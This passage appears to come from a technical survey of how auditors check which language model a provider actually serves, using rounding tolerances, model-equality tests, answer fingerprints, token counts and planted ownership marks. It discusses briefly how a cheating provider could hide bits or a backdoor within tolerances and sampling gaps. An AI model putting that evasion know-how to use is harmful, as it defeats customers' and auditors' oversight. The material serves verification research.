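Mathematicians can calculate guaranteed limits on rounding error, but these are usually much larger than the actual error. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the limit assumes that every rounding errs in the same direction. In practice, the errors partly cancel, and their total tends to grow with the square root of the number of terms, which makes it about 64 times smaller than the limit.

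Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, measured the differences between four types of NVIDIA GPU for each operation in a model. For transformers, the differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the guaranteed limits. They then attacked their own checks, using the model's gradients to search for the most damaging changes that would still pass. Up to 2.4 percent of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the guaranteed limits alone, but none succeeded against limits based on the measured differences, even when those limits were made three times looser.

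This is good evidence that an attacker can do little within the measured noise, but a cleverer attacker might find something Yao and colleagues missed. Their guaranteed limits also assume that chips follow the IEEE 754 standard, which NVIDIA's Tensor Cores don't do with 16-bit numbers. Yao and colleagues ran their models in 32-bit precision (FP32).

TAO is meant for open models, and anyone with similar hardware can challenge a result. As in Verde, the two sides narrow their dispute to a single operation. They then either apply the guaranteed limit to it or let a small committee vote using the measured limit. The vote works only if most of the committee's members are honest.

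Karvonen and colleagues found that when a token differed, there were typically only two or three alternatives, which gives a rough idea of how much a cheat could hide. If a cheat can choose freely among three tokens at one position in 50, a reply of 1,000 tokens could hide about $20 \times \log_2 3 \approx 32$ bits, or four characters of text. A cheat willing to risk a few larger gaps could hide more.

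A backdoor that changes a whole reply would far exceed any of these tolerances, but a verifier who samples one request in a thousand will probably never check that reply.

### When the weights are secret

Karvonen and colleagues say that outsiders can't use their methods on closed models, because the verifier has to run the model herself. A trusted auditor who holds the weights could run the check for them. She would also need the hidden system prompt, the sampling rule and some real replies, so customers or the company would have to share private conversations with her.

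| Method | What the provider supplies | Who needs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | The auditor |
| Token-DiFR | The seed and the sampling rule | The auditor |
| Activation-DiFR | A few compressed activations | The auditor |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens | The auditor |
| HuRef | The weights | The auditor, for both models |
| TokenPrint | Likeliest tokens for 250 prompts | Nobody outside the company, if the auditor trusts the lists |

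TokenPrint also works fairly well with only the five likeliest tokens of the final output, which some services could show to customers.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose AFTUNE, a system for checking a secret model without giving the auditor its weights. It covers both the model's replies and fine-tuning that a company carries out for a customer. AFTUNE divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few layers and, for fine-tuning, a few training steps. The company saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their digests. The customer later picks some blocks at random, and a protected processor on the company's premises recalculates them and reports only whether they passed.

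The system uses exact hashes to check saved numbers and a tolerance to check recalculated ones. The protected processor first hashes the saved numbers, which must match the digests bit for bit because they have not been recalculated. It then repeats the calculation and allows for rounding in the result. Each block fits in the processor's protected memory, so the company can keep using ordinary GPUs for the main work.

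AFTUNE starts from a published digest of the original model, but no developer of a closed model seems to have published one. Jin and colleagues also advise using at least FP32, because the noise in BF16 can hide malicious changes, but companies mostly run their models in 16 bits or fewer.

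## Can outsiders tell which model is answering from its replies?

Most customers of an AI service cannot see the model's weights, activations or probabilities, but they can send questions and read the replies. Replies vary from one request to the next, so a single reply shows little, but several hundred may form a recognisable pattern. Researchers use such patterns to check whether two sets of replies could have come from the same source, or to work out which model on a list most probably wrote a given set.

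### Comparing two sets of replies

When a company hosts an openly published model, a customer can send the same prompts, with the same settings, to the company's endpoint (the address at which it serves the model) and to a reference copy she trusts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies a standard two-sample test to decide whether the two sets of replies come from the same probability distribution.

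Such a test can reject an honest endpoint or miss one that differs. The tester sets the chance of the first error, called the false-alarm rate, in advance, often at 5 percent. The test's power is the chance of catching an endpoint that differs, and it depends on the size of the difference and the number of replies she collects.

Two long replies almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which they have the same token. Let $k(P,P)$ be the average count for two reference replies to the same prompt, $k(Q,Q)$ the average for two of the endpoint's replies, and $k(P,Q)$ the average for one of each. The test uses

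$$D = k(P,P) + k(Q,Q) - 2\,k(P,Q).$$

If two replies from the same side agree at 12 positions on average, but replies from different sides agree at only 9, then $D = 12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. For two identical models, $D$ would be close to 0. To judge whether 6 is suspicious, the tester can randomly split all the replies into two groups, recalculate $D$, and repeat this many times. She rejects the endpoint if the real $D$ is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled values.

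Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered. They used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, and each model continued each snippet ten times, for up to 50 tokens. The alterations included quantizing the weights and adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test's median power was 77.4 percent. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia text. It was much worse at telling a model in FP16 from the same model in FP32.

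"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The tests cost less than a dollar per endpoint and compared each endpoint's replies with those from Meta's released weights. Eleven endpoints failed, though only one or two would be expected to fail by chance at the test's false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Some of the 11 gave replies further from those of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have been. A failed test doesn't show whether the provider quantized the model, made a mistake in the software that chooses the tokens, or did something else.

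Other researchers have had less success with the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually close to 5 percent. The test also rejects 5 percent of honest endpoints, so a 5 percent detection rate is no better than chance. The paper also reports large differences between honest copies of the same model that ran on different serving software.

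A customer of a closed model has no reference copy, but she can compare its current replies with replies she saved earlier from the same endpoint, which may reveal an unannounced change. A safety institute could save replies when it tests a model and repeat the comparison after release. This would be cheap, but it assumes that the company served the claimed model during the test.

### Favourite numbers and favourite smells

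Language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for numbers, letters, colours, cities and the like, using ten tasks in four languages, and treated the frequencies of the answers as a fingerprint. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Llama 3.3 favoured 53 and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner reached the models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The 326,047 replies cost $34.44 in total.

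To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the two lists of frequencies and $m$ is their average, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two models never give the same answer. If one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half, it is about 0.31. Averaged over the tasks, the median was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between the answers of different models.

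An auditor accepts an endpoint if its distance from the claimed model is below a threshold. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of honest endpoints rejected equals the share of dishonest endpoints accepted. It was 7.3 percent with all 40 combinations of task and language, 10.6 percent with eight of them and 23.3 percent with one. If one endpoint in 100 is dishonest, an auditor with a 7.3 percent error rate would raise about eight alarms per 100 endpoints, and about seven of them would be false.

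The provider also affects the fingerprint. The median distance between two providers' versions of the same model was 0.227. For ten of 34 pairs of providers, the distance was above the 5th percentile of the distances between different models. Because 95 percent of the pairs of different models were also above this threshold, it is too low to support Bruckner's description of the ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do.

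Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, instead looks for the best match on a list of 94 models. The questions ask for one word, such as "Name a smell", and the unusual answers are the most informative. Where most models answer "lavender", one might repeatedly answer "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. Parikh put 96 such questions to each model eight times and counted the answers. To identify an unknown model, Parikh gives each candidate a score, adding up

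$$\log \frac{n + 0.1}{N + 0.1\,V}$$

over all the answers received. Here $n$ is how often the candidate gave that answer before, $N$ is how many times Parikh had asked it the question, and $V$ is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave. Take $N = 8$ and $V = 20$. If one candidate answered "petrichor" five times and another never did, the fractions are 0.51 and 0.01, so this one answer makes the first candidate 51 times as likely relative to the second. The 0.1 keeps a single unexpected answer from ruling out a candidate completely.

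| Questions, each asked once | Correct model identified |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

Random guessing would be right 1.1 percent of the time. Parikh then queried ten of the models through one hosting company, DeepInfra, under random code names, and recorded the guesses before looking up the names. All ten guesses were right when all the questions were asked twice, and eight were right with the best 20 questions. The sample is small, and some of the original answers may also have come from DeepInfra, since OpenRouter uses it as a provider.

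In an audit of 96 OpenRouter endpoints that cost $7.20, 92 came out as the model they claimed to be.

*One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a model from a single reply. The researchers ask a model to list 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 on instinct, without calculating or using tools. They trained a classifier to use how often each number appears and how each number relates to those before it. The classifier picked the right model out of 51 for 92.72 percent of replies. With five replies from the same model, its accuracy rose to 97.39 percent. With only the first 32 numbers of one reply, it was right half the time.

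### When the true model isn't on the list

The accuracies reported by Parikh and by Meng and colleagues are closed-set, meaning that the true model was always one of the candidates and the method had to choose one of them. In practice, a provider might be running an unlisted model, such as a private fine-tuned version or a model released last week. The method would then wrongly name the most similar candidate. If a fifth of the endpoints in an audit ran unlisted models, a method with 92.5 percent closed-set accuracy would be right at most about 74 percent of the time, and its output would not show which answers to distrust.

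Parikh did not test whether the method can recognise an unlisted model, but one of the four mismatches in the audit suggests how a failure might look. An endpoint that claimed to serve DeepSeek V4 Flash gave answers closest to those of Qwen 3.8 27B in the first run and to those of Grok 4.5 in two later ones. Parikh concludes only that the evidence points away from the claimed model.

Even when answers match the wrong model on the list, there can be an innocent explanation. Another endpoint claimed to serve Kimi K2.5, but its answers matched the older Kimi K2. Answers from other providers of Kimi K2.5 also matched Kimi K2 when Parikh turned off reasoning, the thinking step before the answer, so the endpoint's provider had probably just turned reasoning off.

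Bruckner's check doesn't need a list of candidate models, because the auditor compares the endpoint only with the model the provider claims to be serving. But the 7.3 percent error rate comes from comparing every model with every other, and most of those pairs are unrelated. A provider trying to save money unnoticed would be more likely to substitute a closely related model.

### Close relatives, number formats and hidden prompts

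Close relatives are the hardest to separate. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 models using characters instead of tokens, their test caught every substitution except those within the Llama family, where its power was about 75 percent. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern. With four or more replies, their classifier always named the right developer, but it still confused neighbouring releases:

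| True model | Mistaken for | With one reply | With five replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.1% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 36.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.5% | 32.7% |

The one-reply figures come from only 11 to 14 test replies per model. Most of the Gemini errors were 3.7 mistaken for 3.8, and the reverse happened in only 3.6 percent of cases. The classifier was trained on twice as many examples of 3.8 as of 3.7, which may have biased it towards 3.8. Extra replies help little if two models have nearly the same habits, and an overall accuracy of 97 percent can hide this.

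Snapshots of one model raise the same difficulty. Parikh found that Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers closer to those of a later release, Mistral Small 2603. Parikh couldn't tell whether Mistral was serving the newer model under the old name or whether the 12 tokens of hidden text that the endpoint added to every request had changed the old model's answers.

Results for quantized copies depend on the model and the question. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, which asks for coin flips, digits and other random choices. In its tests on a small Qwen model, some questions exposed a 4-bit copy and others didn't. A provider can also send only part of its traffic to the cheaper copy. If it sends a fraction $\varepsilon$ there, and each such request gives the copy away with probability $q$, the number of requests needed to catch it with probability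 $1 - \delta$ is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\, q}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $q = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 150 requests. With $q = 0.02$, it would be 1,500, and honest replies that look suspicious by chance would hide the signal. IRIS could not detect small changes in temperature and could reliably detect only a drop to zero.

System prompts cause errors in the other direction, because they change an honest model's replies. Parikh added "You are a helpful assistant." to the requests for 14 models, and accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. Giving the model a name and a friendly persona lowered it by 9 to 16 points. System prompts affect two-sample tests more, because these tests are designed to detect any difference. Parikh cites a study in which Gao and colleagues' test rejected 67 percent of honest models once the provider added a hidden prompt. A related test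 rejected 53 percent. Karvonen and colleagues explain that this test ranks the endpoint's reply among about 100 replies from a local copy, using the probabilities that the copy assigns.

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, try to identify models despite hidden prompts. They ask a service questions suited to it, such as medical ones for a medical assistant, and look for the candidate model whose behaviour best fits the replies. They use the replies because a model tends to give a high probability to text it wrote itself, whatever its instructions were. Under 18 different system prompts, they identified the right model among 27 candidates 80.6 percent of the time. They also report that the method can reject a service that matches no candidate.

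A provider who expects any of these tests can try to defeat it.

### Counting tokens

Many services report how many tokens each request contained, because customers pay by the token. Models from one developer often split text into tokens in the same way, so an outsider could try to identify a model's family from the counts alone.

*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) compared the token counts that different endpoints reported for the same 30 texts, which included English, Chinese, computer code and emoji. For each pair of endpoints, Chen subtracted one count from the other for every text. The pair's score was the share of texts with the most common difference. If one endpoint reports 12, 20, 31, 8 and 45 tokens for five texts and another reports 15, 23, 34, 11 and 49, the differences are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, so the score is 0.8. A constant difference would come from text that one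 provider adds to every request.

Chen used 12 pairs of endpoints to choose a threshold of 0.725, which separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly, and then applied it unchanged to 12 new pairs. Six of these gave no usable result because the services limited the number of requests, refused them or left out the token counts. Among the other six, the method recognised two of the four related pairs and correctly rejected both unrelated ones. The two related pairs it missed were two versions of Qwen 3.8 and two versions of DeepSeek V4.

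With only six pairs, the success rate is very uncertain. The experiment is still useful, because reporting only the first 12 pairs would have shown perfect accuracy. Two models from the same family can split or package text differently, so Chen concludes that matching counts show that models process text the same way, not that they share an origin.

Token counts were more useful in Parikh's audit, where there was already a specific suspicion. An endpoint listed as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. When Parikh sent it three messages, it reported 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same counts as other Gemma 4 endpoints, whereas Maverick endpoints reported 15, 40 and 21. Two of its three replies also identified the model as Gemma 4. The provider responded that it was serving Meta's official version of Maverick but did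 not address the token counts. The endpoint was no longer listed a few days later.

### Marks planted by the owner

A developer can also train a secret mark into its model. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a method for proving that a suspect model came from one's own:

1. The owner writes ten questions that ordinary users are very unlikely to ask, and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
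2. For each question, the owner hashes the question together with the full lists of questions and answers. The last byte of the digest is a number from 0 to 255, and it selects the answer.
3. The owner trains the model until it gives the selected answers. Ordinary questions in the same training keep the rest of its behaviour almost unchanged.
4. To prove ownership later, the owner reveals the lists and puts the questions to the suspect model. Two correct answers out of ten are enough.

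In tests, an unmarked model gave the selected answer to a question less than once in 1,000 attempts. Ten questions form 45 pairs, so the chance that an unmarked model gets two right is about

$$45 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^2 = 0.000045.$$

The hash prevents a simple fraud, in which someone asks another company's model ten questions, writes down the answers and claims to have planted them. The calculation assumes that the claimant fixed the lists in advance. Someone who could try many lists would eventually find one that matched twice by luck, so an owner's claim is stronger if the owner deposits the lists, or a commitment to them, with a third party before releasing the model.

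The mark identifies a model's owner but not its version. Russinovich and colleagues designed it to survive fine-tuning, since a thief would probably fine-tune a stolen model, and it did in most of their tests. Both the original and a heavily modified copy can therefore pass. An owner could plant a different mark in each release, but any copy made from a release would carry that release's mark too. A customer can't use the mark to find out whether her provider has quantized or altered a model, and she couldn't plant one herself. The hash in this method covers only the questions and answers, so it doesn't tie the mark to any particular set of weights.

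### Two runs of the same recipe

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested whether models retrained from the same recipe give recognisably different replies. They trained three models with a billion weights each on the same 100 billion tokens, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The models then continued the openings of a million web pages, and a classifier learned to tell their texts apart. They repeated this with other groups of models:

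| What differed between the models | Texts attributed to the right model | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and much else (six public models) | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Number of weights | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Learning rate | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Random seed | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Starting weights only | 39.9% | 33.3% |

A single text is therefore weak evidence of which of two runs produced it, but many texts together are stronger evidence. If the classifier's errors were independent and evenly spread, a vote over 100 texts would pick the right seed about 98 percent of the time. Reaching the same accuracy for models that differed only in their starting weights would take about 400 texts. This requires first collecting a very large sample from each model. A later paper, cited in *DistDNA* (2026), claims in its title that fingerprints can even reveal the seed.

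Suzuki and colleagues did not test runs that use the same seed and differ only in rounding, as an honest auditor's rerun on different chips would. If large language models are as sensitive to a one-bit change as Summers and Dinneen's small networks were, such runs would be distinguishable too.

An auditor who retrains a model and compares replies faces much the same problem as one who compares digests. With enough replies, a two-sample test would reject the developer's model even if the developer had followed the recipe exactly. With fewer replies, an altered model could pass. Even a perfect match would not prove that the weights are identical, because a network with reordered units can give the same replies.
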